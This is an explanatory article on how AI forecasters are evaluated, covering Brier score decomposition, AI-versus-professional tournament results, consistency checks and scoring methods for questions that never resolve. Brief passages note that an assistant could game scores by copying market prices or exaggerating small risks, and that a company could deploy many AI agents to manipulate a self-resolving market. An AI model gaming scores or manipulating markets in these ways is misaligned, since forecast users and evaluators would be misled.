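Assistant A is ahead, but four questions provide very little evidence that it forecasts better. Scoring the forecasts didn't require deciding which class of elections or mergers these events belonged to. On any subject, stating the wrong probability makes an assistant's expected score worse, and these losses add up over many questions while good and bad luck tend to cancel out.

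Dawid defended this way of judging forecasters in 1984 with the prequential principle, that an assessment should depend only on the forecasts actually made and the outcomes that followed. The forecaster's method doesn't matter, and neither does what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently. This suits AI systems, whose reasoning is hard to inspect. But it also means that the score doesn't reward an assistant for reasoning well from a poll that turned out to be fraudulent, or penalize it for a lucky guess.

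It takes more questions for luck to average out when their outcomes are correlated. The same polling error may affect thirty Senate races on one night, so together they provide much less evidence of a forecaster's skill than thirty unrelated questions would.

Forecasters' scores can also be compared fairly only if they answer the same questions, preferably on the same day. Astral Codex Ten points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Easy questions improve a Brier score too. An assistant that correctly gives 4% to every plant has an expected average score of 0.038, while one that correctly gives 50% to a set of close elections has an expected average of 0.25. The first assistant's score is better only because its questions were easier.

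### What the average score contains

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split an average Brier score into parts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an assistant says 72% on 100 questions, of which 62 resolve "yes", and 10% on another 100, of which 14 do. Overall, 38% of the events happen, and the average score is 0.184. It consists of:

- 0.236 for the difficulty of the questions, which is what the assistant would have scored by saying 38% every time
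- plus 0.006 for poor calibration, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened (10 points in one group and 4 in the other)
- minus 0.058 for separating likely events from unlikely ones, the average squared gap between how often the events happened in each group and the overall 38%

The last part measures the useful portion of sharpness. An assistant can make its forecasts sharper by exaggerating, but it gets this credit only if the events in its high group happen more often than those in its low group. For a perfectly calibrated assistant, the credit equals the average squared distance of its forecasts from the base rate.

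In this example, separating the events affects the score about ten times as much as calibration does. If the assistant had said 62% and 14%, its score would have improved only from 0.184 to 0.178. The calibration error could still harm some users. Someone who acts only on probabilities above 65% would have acted on all hundred of the 72% forecasts, even though those events happened too rarely to justify it.

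Small samples make calibration look worse than it is. With only ten forecasts of 72%, even a perfectly calibrated assistant would have an average calibration penalty of about 0.02 by chance, more than three times the penalty in the example. Analysts usually group forecasts such as 70%, 72% and 75% to get larger samples, but this can hide differences between them.

### Telling 4% from 2%

Scores work worst for risks like the one at the chemical plant. Suppose the assistant gives 4% for each of many plants and a sceptic gives 2%. An accident doubles the odds that the assistant is right. A year without an accident raises the sceptic's odds by a factor of only 0.98/0.96, or about 1.02, but such years are much more common, so the two effects largely cancel.

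If the true rate is 4%, it takes an average of about 380 plant-years, with about 15 accidents, to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 in the assistant's favour. If the true rate is 2%, it takes about 470 to reach the same ratio in the sceptic's favour. A hundred plants are too few, because a true rate of 4% would produce two accidents or fewer 23% of the time. These figures assume that accidents are independent, which they would not be if several plants had bought the same faulty valve.

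A two-point gap takes even more questions to detect near the middle of the scale. Separating 72% from 70% to the same standard would take about 3,000 questions, but few decisions depend on that difference, whereas going from 2% to 4% doubles the neighbour's risk.

Saying 4% when 2% is right worsens the Brier score by only 0.0004 on average, so an assistant could double every small risk it was asked about with little effect on its ranking. The logarithmic score is more sensitive to ratios between small probabilities, but using it doesn't add any accidents to the data. An assistant's developers could collect several hundred cases in one year by asking it about several hundred plants, while the neighbour would get only one case from her plant.

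### AI forecasters against professionals

Metaculus's FutureEval tournament series provides the cleanest comparison between AI and human forecasters. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions, and the organisers hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, a team's score is 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome and q is the probability the other team gave to that outcome.

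*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bot team's average score in each of six seasons. The last column shows what each average would mean on a yes-or-no question where the professionals gave the actual outcome a 72% probability.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | Bots' equivalent of 72% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 64% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 66% |
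| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 60% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 59% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 71% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 72% |

The professionals won by 0.26 points per question in the summer, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5% of the time, so the result gives no reason to think the professionals were better. It doesn't prove that the teams were equal either, because the gap and p-value imply a standard error of about 3 points, and the professionals could plausibly be 6 points better or worse.

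Four individual professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots to the team didn't help, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The spring results also show how much a proper score depends on rare large differences. The professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were bigger. On the 63 yes-or-no questions, the professionals led by an average of 2.51 points. Over all 63, that lead amounts to a likelihood ratio of roughly 5 in their favour, less than the ratio of 8 from the single Millennium question.

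ForecastBench has many more questions but a weaker comparison with people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, a one-sided test of the hypothesis of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. According to the post, the results fit parity better than superiority.

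*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human scores date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, although they normally do discuss and update them. The institute had acknowledged that its statistical comparison with the 2024 scores becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. A reader of the institute's earlier post, *How well can large language models predict the future*, made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a group of people.

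The people and the AI systems didn't answer the same questions either. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) notes that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day, and that none of their market questions (those taken from prediction platforms) overlap with the ones the AI systems answered. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's on each question. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 and the market averaged 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173. Cassi's was slightly better, at −0.0220.

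This adjustment would be unfair if the market were easier to beat on some kinds of question and one side got more of those questions. Dominus finds that the market is generally easier to beat when its price is near 50%, but that correcting for the mix of questions changes the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006. A more serious problem is that the human scores are old. FutureEval avoids this problem by using current professionals, and its results also suggest that the gap is now small.

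Results from the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, were similar. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August 2026, and that he had changed his mind about how close they were to human forecasters. He works with Preseen, which makes one of these systems. The cup has only about fifty questions a season, and Astral Codex Ten found that only two of the people in the spring top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer.

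### Do forecasters add anything to the price?

ForecastBench gives its forecasters the market price for each question taken from a prediction market, ten days before their forecasts are due. An assistant could therefore score well on these questions by repeating the price. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

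Dominus compared 527 sets of forecasts, each covering at least fifty resolved market questions, with the market. After a correction for running so many tests, 442 scored significantly worse than the market and none scored significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest to scoring significantly better, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. These uncorrected values are reasonable to consider because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before Dominus ran the tests.

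The test compared the 442 with the price on the day the forecasts were due, not, as Dominus describes it, with the price they were given. The later price was ten days newer and noticeably more accurate. The older price is the fairer comparison, and it would score 70.9 on ForecastBench's index, where higher is better. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than that. The superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi scored 76.6.

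The institute's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than the 50 for always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, which is still worse than the price alone. Better systems depend less on prices. The Bridgewater forecaster scored well on market questions even when its developers blocked access to prices, though news articles may have given it some idea of the odds.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system only matched the market in forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. In its explanation of one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions, for example by holding at 100% for a rate cut in September 2025 while the market was in the low 90s. Their overall record could be good evidence, but this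 example is weak because, if the market was at 92%, the cut gives a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.92, or about 1.09, in the superforecasters' favour.

A user who can see a market price of 70% for the election needs to know whether the assistant's move from 70% to 72% is likely to be an improvement. The assistant's overall score doesn't show this, because most of the score may come from the price. Scoring the assistant against the price gives only a rough indication, because half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room to improve.

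### Records on unusual questions

The Forecasting Research Institute considers its market questions a good test of judgment about novel, one-off events. Good Judgment replies that its examples include whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Databases can settle both. FutureEval's typical questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, are similarly clear-cut and resolve within months. Questions about a national election are fairly similar to these, but questions about a chemical plant that never appears in the news are not.

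Astral Codex Ten asked two AI forecasters about a much stranger event, a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave it 1% and 2.2%. The author rejected both figures because such a treaty was probably outside what the systems were good at, but he admitted that this was also the first time they had really challenged his views. Tournament records contain too few comparable questions to show whether he was right.

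Forecasts about AI provide some evidence that forecasting skill doesn't always carry over from one subject to another. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reviewed 18 months of them and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitics, underestimated progress more than AI experts did. The Millennium forecast fits that pattern, which makes it harder to dismiss as bad luck. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was almost exactly right for one set of very hard maths problems (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and 20 points too low for a test of hacking skills. It seems reasonable for a user to trust the leading forecasters much less on AI progress and only slightly less on elections.

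Conditional questions, such as how likely a recession is if the governing party wins, are another weakness of AI systems. Alexander reports that the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions in the institute's tests about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement.

The institute is now studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Unlike an election, a saved game can be replayed from the same position many times, so researchers can compare a forecast with how often the outcome follows. They can also replay it with one decision changed to see what difference that makes. Alexander thinks the gap between ordinary and conditional forecasting may be about the same in the game as in the real world, but nobody has shown that yet.

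## What can be tested before any outcome is known?

A user can catch some bad conditional forecasts before any outcome is known by checking whether an assistant's answers are consistent. Suppose an assistant gives the governing party a 50% chance of winning, a 40% chance that taxes rise if it wins, and a 30% chance that it wins and taxes rise. The first two answers imply 20% for the third, so at least one of the three is wrong, though the user can't tell which.

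A consistency check asks a forecaster logically related questions and measures how far the answers break the rules of probability. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such checks for tasks where nobody can judge an individual answer, because the system is better than people or the answer lies in the future. Chess engines already outplay everyone, yet one engine's estimate of the winning chances changed by as much as 69% when a position was rotated or mirrored, which makes no difference to the game.

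Fluri and his co-authors also tested the forecasts of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for consistency. The probabilities of an event and its opposite had to add up to 100%, and rewording a question wasn't supposed to change the answer. Forecasts of a running total, such as how many people will have climbed Everest by a given year, couldn't fall in later years. Conditional probabilities had to obey Bayes' rule. GPT-4 strongly violated the rule about opposites in 11% of cases and Bayes' rule in 59%, but each check had its own scale, so the two figures aren't really comparable.

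### The trader's profit

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) scores every check on one scale, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. This builds on the Dutch book argument, but prices move as the trader bets, which keeps the profit finite.

The forecaster's probabilities are the opening prices in an automated market. A trader who changes a price later receives the natural logarithm of the new probability of what happened divided by the old one, in dollars. Raising a win from 50% to 52.9% earns 5.66 cents if the party wins and costs 6.00 cents if it loses. In the tax example, the trader does best with these prices:

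| Question | Old price | New price | Wins, taxes rise | Wins, taxes don't rise | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party wins | 50% | 52.9% | +5.66¢ | +5.66¢ | −6.00¢ |
| Taxes rise if it wins | 40% | 46.6% | +15.29¢ | −11.66¢ | void |
| Party wins and taxes rise | 30% | 24.7% | −19.60¢ | +7.35¢ | +7.35¢ |
| Total | | | +1.35¢ | +1.35¢ | +1.35¢ |

The new prices are consistent, since 46.6% of 52.9% is 24.7%. The trader gains 1.35 cents whatever happens, so the forecaster's inconsistency score is 0.0135. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. They allow smaller scores because even a good forecaster's answers vary a little. Giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite scores about 0.01. An assistant that gave 72% for a win and 35% against would score 0.0057 and pass.

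The logarithm makes the measure stricter near 0% and 100%. An assistant that gives 50% to an event and 40% to its opposite scores 0.010. One that gives 4% to an accident at the plant and 86% to no accident scores 0.033, although both pairs add up to 90%. The higher score seems right, because the second pair leaves the neighbour unsure whether the risk is 4% or 14%.

A second measure compares the gap with random error. It assumes a forecaster who simulates the future 400 times and reports how often each event occurs. For such a forecaster, the gap in the tax example would be about 3.6 standard deviations, above the limit of 2.58.

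### Ten checks and the Brier score

Paleka and colleagues wanted to know whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, so they needed questions with known outcomes that couldn't have been in the models' training data. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and used GPT-4o to write 1,000 more from news articles, all resolving between May and August 2024. Most questions written from a news story resolve "yes", so they also had GPT-4o write variants, for example about a different country.

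GPT-4o then combined the questions into sets such as A, B and "A and B". It rated how relevant the questions in each pair were to each other, to avoid conditional questions about unrelated topics, such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. A model then rejected sets that lacked the intended logical structure. The forecasters were eight models, all now superseded, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview. Some were tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Most of the forecasters answered 5,000 sets, with every question asked separately.

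The table gives the correlation between a forecaster's average inconsistency, measured by the trader's profit, and its Brier score. A positive figure means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last column shows whether a forecaster could pass the check by answering 50% to everything.

| What the answers must satisfy | Market questions | News questions | 50% passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
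| A and "not A" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| A reworded question gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| If A guarantees B, B is at least as likely | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| "A and B" is within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| "A or B" is within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| A plus B equals "A and B" plus "A or B" | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B without A" | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
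| A times "B if A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| A equals the weighted average of "A if B" and "A if not B" | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The second measure gave higher overall correlations, 0.85 and 0.66. Some of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. The error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, so consistency, as measured by the trader's profit, was only a slightly better guide to forecasting skill than an exam. The figures for market questions also come from only 14 forecasters, several of which share a model. With so few, the 0.62 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

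The rule from the tax example was the best predictor of which forecasters would be accurate, and it worked well on both sets of questions, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The simplest check, on opposites, had no such success. On news questions, the forecasters that did worse on it were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

The link is even closer for newer models in one narrow area, stock returns. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found a correlation of 0.91 between the rankings by coherence and by Brier score. The Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while the guaranteed profit varied by a factor of about 100. Some of the models may have seen the returns in training, which would distort their measured accuracy.

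### Questions about 2028 and beyond

Paleka and colleagues also released a benchmark of 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028, combined into 3,000 sets. One question is whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union before 2028. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, failed 66% of the checks that used the tax example's rule, 49% of those on opposites and 7% of those on consequences. Developers can compare forecasters on these questions now, and a model can't have learned the outcomes from its training data. Once the outcomes are known, developers can also check whether the more consistent forecasters were more accurate over several years, which the 2024 questions couldn't test.

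Forecasts for distant dates may be less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per dollar staked, compared with 0.2 cents for the next day's return.

### Consistent ignorance

A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks. It is somewhat reassuring that the three it fails include the two that best tracked accuracy. But a slightly cleverer forecaster could treat every basic question as an independent coin toss, giving 50% to A, 50% to B, 25% to both and 75% to either. It would pass all ten checks on such questions without knowing anything about the world.

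This matters more once developers train models to be consistent, because the link between consistency and accuracy might then disappear. Paleka and colleagues tried a simple version with GPT-4o mini. For each question, their program also asked a related one, such as its opposite, and replaced the model's answer with the trader's price. It could repeat the process on the corrected answers. The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds. Lower is better in every column.

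| Corrected using | Failed on opposites | Failed on rewording | Average inconsistency, all checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43% | 27% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Opposites | 9% | 17% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Rewordings | 44% | 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Opposites and rewordings | 6% | 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| "A if B" and "A if not B" | 53% | 18% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Of the five versions, the one that did best on opposites and rewordings had the worst Brier score, so anyone choosing a forecaster by those two checks would have picked the least accurate. Two of the other corrections improved accuracy, so consistency training isn't necessarily harmful. But after a model is trained on a check, a good score on that check is no longer much evidence of accuracy.

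Accuracy can fall even though the trader's prices are guaranteed to do better, because the guarantee covers the total logarithmic score for the whole set of questions, not the score for each one. If an assistant gives a party a 72% chance of winning and a 35% chance of losing, the trader's price for a win is 68.6%. If the party wins, using the trader's prices makes the forecast of a win worse but improves the forecast of a loss by slightly more. If a model handles negated questions badly, averaging those answers with its better ones could therefore make the better ones less accurate, which may be what happened here.

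Other attempts have had similarly mixed results. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite, strong violations on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on rewordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model, OpenForecaster-8B, trained for forecasting rather than consistency. The trader's profit against it fell by 15% overall and by 75% on "A and B" questions, but rose by 46% on opposites. Matta and colleagues found that common ways of reducing calibration error left violations of the probability rules unchanged.

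Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the guaranteed loss as a training penalty. The penalty would cover every rule that applies to a chosen set of events, so avoiding it should be harder than passing one or two separate checks. The coin-toss forecaster would still incur no penalty. Andrews intends the penalty to be used alongside other training signals.

### Rewording and repeated runs

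The simplest check is to ask the model the same question again. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made each of 6,075 forecasts three times, and about 96% of the variation was between cases rather than between repeated runs. A user who asks three times and gets 72%, 71% and 73% has learned that the number isn't random, but the model could be making the same mistake each time.

Rewording is a harder test. Fluri and his co-authors reworded each of 104 questions three ways, and for one question in eight, GPT-4's answers to different wordings were more than 20 percentage points apart. They also asked questions four times in identical words, and found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of such large gaps. In Paleka and colleagues' later rewording checks, a model fails if its answers to different wordings are further apart than roughly 50% and 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini failed more than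 half of these checks.

Some of these failures may be due to how the questions were worded. Fluri and his co-authors paired a question about whether a banana variety's share of exports will fall below half "by 2035" with one that says "before 2035", which a careful reader could take as a different deadline. The researchers checked the rewordings by hand but acknowledge that they may have missed some that changed the meaning.

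In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent after irrelevant remarks and when the prompt named the company behind the stock. The order of questions can matter too. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) describes language models' sensitivity to order and format as well documented, though it concerns models used as stand-ins for survey respondents, not as forecasters.

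Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, separated inconsistency from random variation by asking each question twice. They tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text, on classifying passages rather than on forecasts. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 100% by 6.4 points on average, about five times what the variation between repeated runs would produce in a coherent system. Averaging more runs would therefore remove little of the inconsistency. Andrews and Sarkar similarly found that averaging up to five runs improved coherence only modestly.

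Asking the related questions together makes a much bigger difference, and it nearly removed the incoherence in the stock-return tests. Filbry and colleagues gave three models 30 sets of related questions based on ForecastBench. When each question had its own chat, a bookmaker could exploit the answers to more than half of the sets for almost every model and type of check. When the questions in a set shared a chat, the exploitable share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single set for Gemma 4. So if a user hears 72% for a win and asks about a loss in the same chat, she will probably get 28%, but the model may simply have subtracted 72 from 100. She would learn more by asking about the loss in a new chat.

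## How can a forecast be scored if its question never resolves?

Consistency checks don't need outcomes, but a forecaster can pass them all and still be wrong. Outcomes usually reveal this eventually. Some questions, however, never produce a usable outcome, for several reasons.

The outcome may be too far off. A forecast about 2040 can't be scored until 2040, long after the company has replaced the model that made it.

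A what-if question can't be scored if its condition never comes true. For example, the plant's neighbour might ask how likely an accident would be with a new valve, but the owner keeps the old one. Alexander notes that prediction markets refund the bets in such cases. Forecasters still have an incentive to be honest, but a weaker one. If the condition has a 5% chance of coming true, the penalty for a careless answer is, on average, a twentieth of what it would be on an ordinary question.

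Many what-if questions are about causes, and these cannot be resolved even when the condition comes true. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mask mandate during the Covid pandemic. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying, so a forecaster could expect more deaths in a year with a mandate than in a year without one, while still believing that mandates save lives. Counting the deaths after a mandate would not show how many people would have died without it.

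People may also be unable to measure the outcome or agree on what it was. The United States keeps no routine count of colds, and Bright Line Watch's forecasters disagreed about whether some events in their survey had already happened. When a question has no proper answer, the organisers usually annul it and don't score the forecasts.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues at FutureSearch estimated how often questions fail to resolve. They had language models write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025 and later look up the answers. An expert checked a random 100 by hand and found three that needed annulling. A government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources named in the other two didn't publish the required figures.

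From these three cases, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 3.9% of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. The true rate could be between about 1% and 8%, so their questions may be no better than those on Metaculus.

The automated system gave the wrong result for four of the hundred questions, which implies an error rate of about 4.9%. It resolved one "yes" question as "no" and one "no" question as "yes", and it answered two questions that it should have annulled. Three copies of Gemini 3 Pro, which did most of the resolving, disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions. Without a second model to break ties, they would have annulled none.

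Such errors matter most for small probabilities. Suppose a system records 2% of outcomes the wrong way round. Events with a true probability of 72% will seem to happen 71% of the time, which hardly matters. But events with a true probability of 4% will seem to happen 5.8% of the time, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster of plant accidents will seem to underestimate their probability by almost a third.

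### Two AI forecasters on 2040

The outcome of Astral Codex Ten's question about whether respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040 is years away and hard to measure. FutureSearch's system gave 7%, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. Even if the outcome is clear, the two systems' scores will barely differ. If infections don't halve, their Brier scores will be 0.005 and 0.008.

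The post's author found the agreement encouraging. It suggests that the two systems understood the question in roughly the same way and that neither number was a wild guess, but it is weaker evidence that the numbers are accurate. If the two systems' errors were independent, each with a standard deviation of 3 points, their forecasts would still land within 1.8 points of each other about a third of the time.

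Agreement between two systems' forecasts may be no evidence of accuracy. Suppose a reader already knows how large the systems' errors tend to be, and each system's errors follow a bell curve of the same width. The gap between the two forecasts depends on the difference between the errors, while the accuracy of their average depends on the sum. For errors like these, the sum and the difference are statistically independent, so a small gap doesn't make the average any more likely to be right. Agreement helps only if the reader doesn't know how large the errors tend to be. Close forecasts then suggest either that the errors are small or that the systems share them.

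The systems could easily share errors here. AI forecasters are usually built on frontier models such as ChatGPT or Claude, according to Astral Codex Ten, so these two may have used similar models. Any researcher would also soon find FutureSearch's main reasons: more than 200 viruses cause colds, fifty years of vaccine research have failed, and few people will use a nasal spray regularly to avoid a mild illness.

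The superforecaster's answer adds some information because she isn't a language model, but she may well have relied on the same facts. People and AI systems can also make the same mistake, as they did when the best human forecasters and the best AI systems gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem in 2026.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

An organiser who can't score forecasters against an outcome can score them against each other. Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, in which the organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and splits them into two panels that don't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other panel's median.

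The idea is that a forecaster who expects the other panel to research the question carefully can best predict its answer by doing the same research. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. Each can write 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers would win if all three people chose it. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and that anyone who does it will arrive at 500 million, they can win only by writing 500 million too.

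The method also rewards forecasters for leaving out what others don't know. A panellist who has heard that the plant's valve is new believes the risk is 1%, but if she thinks the other panel hasn't heard, she will score better by writing 4%. Karger and colleagues recommend large panels whose members share information. If each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding out about the valve, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. But a person who finds out has to convince the others, because one forecast hardly moves a median of fifty.

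A panellist also has an incentive to copy the other panel's biases. If she believes the governing party has a 72% chance but expects the other panel to say 65%, she earns most by saying 65%.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who answered ten questions on topics such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, each with a different way to win a $100 bonus. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions. The table gives each group's median error, on a scale where lower is better and 0 is the average of the group with no reward for accuracy.

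| Group | Error of best guesses | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reward for matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reward for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters did as well on the main measure as people who tried to match the outcome, and slightly worse on the second measure (p = 0.03). This is good evidence that predicting experts can motivate people about as well as predicting the facts. But the superforecasters were themselves trying to match the outcome, so this isn't quite a test of two panels predicting each other. The questions also resolved within a month. On questions that take twenty years to resolve, the experts could be much further from the truth, and people who matched them would be too.

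The second study used two real panels of about a dozen forecasters each. In the summer of 2020, they predicted how many Americans would die of Covid, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of thirteen policies, with everything else unchanged. The panels ranked the policies similarly, with correlations of 0.83 for deaths in 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. Some of this agreement was almost guaranteed, because one policy combined three others on the list and any sensible forecaster would rank it above each of them.

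Nobody can check how many lives each policy would have saved, but the forecasts that assumed no new policy did resolve. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and almost 379,000 people died. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. Later research supported parts of the policy ranking, such as the low rank of a ban on large gatherings. It found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had considered the best single policy, though most real orders were looser than the one they were asked about.

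A good reciprocal score therefore shows that a forecaster can predict what a capable panel will conclude. Its value as evidence that the forecast is accurate depends on the panel, because two panels that both expect far too few deaths can still score well against each other.

### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) replaces the other panel with a later, better-informed forecaster. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts, and state a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with some small fixed probability, and the last forecast is used in place of the outcome.

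Forecasters earn money for moving the number closer to the last forecast. If someone raises the governing party's chances from 60% to 72%, and the last forecast is *r*, the payment in dollars is

*r* × ln(0.72/0.60) + (1 − *r*) × ln(0.28/0.40)

They earn 7.5 cents if the last forecast is 80% and lose 8.7 cents if it is 50%. The trader in the consistency checks was paid by the same formula, except that *r* was the actual outcome, 1 or 0.

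Honest forecasters can expect better scores because, under Bayesian reasoning, their best prediction of a later forecast is their own current probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 72% chance of winning, and a later forecaster will see one more poll. A party that is going to win has a 60% chance of leading in that poll, and a party that is going to lose has a 35% chance. The later forecast will be about 82% if the party leads and 61% if it doesn't. Weighted by how likely each result is, these average exactly 72%.

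This fails if the forecaster can mislead later forecasters. In the example, the payment is 33 cents if both the forecaster and the last forecaster say 95%, but only 3 cents if both say 72%. A forecaster could therefore earn more by exaggerating, if the others believe it. To prevent this, Srinivasan and colleagues pay the last few forecasters a flat fee and score everyone else against a much later forecaster. By then, enough independent information has arrived to outweigh an exaggeration. They prove that with enough forecasters in between, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

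The payment rule also discourages lazy forecasting. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody improves on the previous forecast, so nobody is paid. Under reciprocal scoring, two panels that settle on the same lazy answer get the best possible score.

The proof assumes rational forecasters who start from the same prior. It also assumes that each brings some new information, which is independent of the others' information given the outcome. Ten assistants that have all read the same flawed poll don't meet the independence condition, because they all bring the same piece of information. Srinivasan and colleagues haven't tested their market on people or AI systems, and they call such tests the most important next step.

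Manipulation is another worry. In an ordinary market, if someone pushes the price too high or too low, others can profit by correcting it, because the event will resolve. Here, they profit only if the last forecaster is honest. If 10 of 100 participants want to push the number up, one of them will make the last forecast about 10% of the time. AI could make manipulation easier, since a company that wanted a low estimate for its plant could enter hundreds of agents. An organiser could reserve the last places for trusted forecasters, but would need to know whom to trust.

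In effect, the market scores forecasters on how well they predict later opinion. This is useful if later opinion will be better informed, as opinion about colds probably will be once the first large trials of new treatments finish. If the market closes within a week, it mostly rewards guessing what people will think by then.

### Do AI forecasters share their errors?

Both methods work poorly if forecasters make the same mistakes, and several studies suggest that language models often do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now out of date, on 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three are effectively one forecaster with noise added.

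That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. Suppose half the questions resolve "yes", and two forecasters independently pick random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation between their errors would still be 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86.

Spiro's better evidence is that all three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 points on average. Averaging their forecasts wouldn't remove this error, because all three models err in the same direction.

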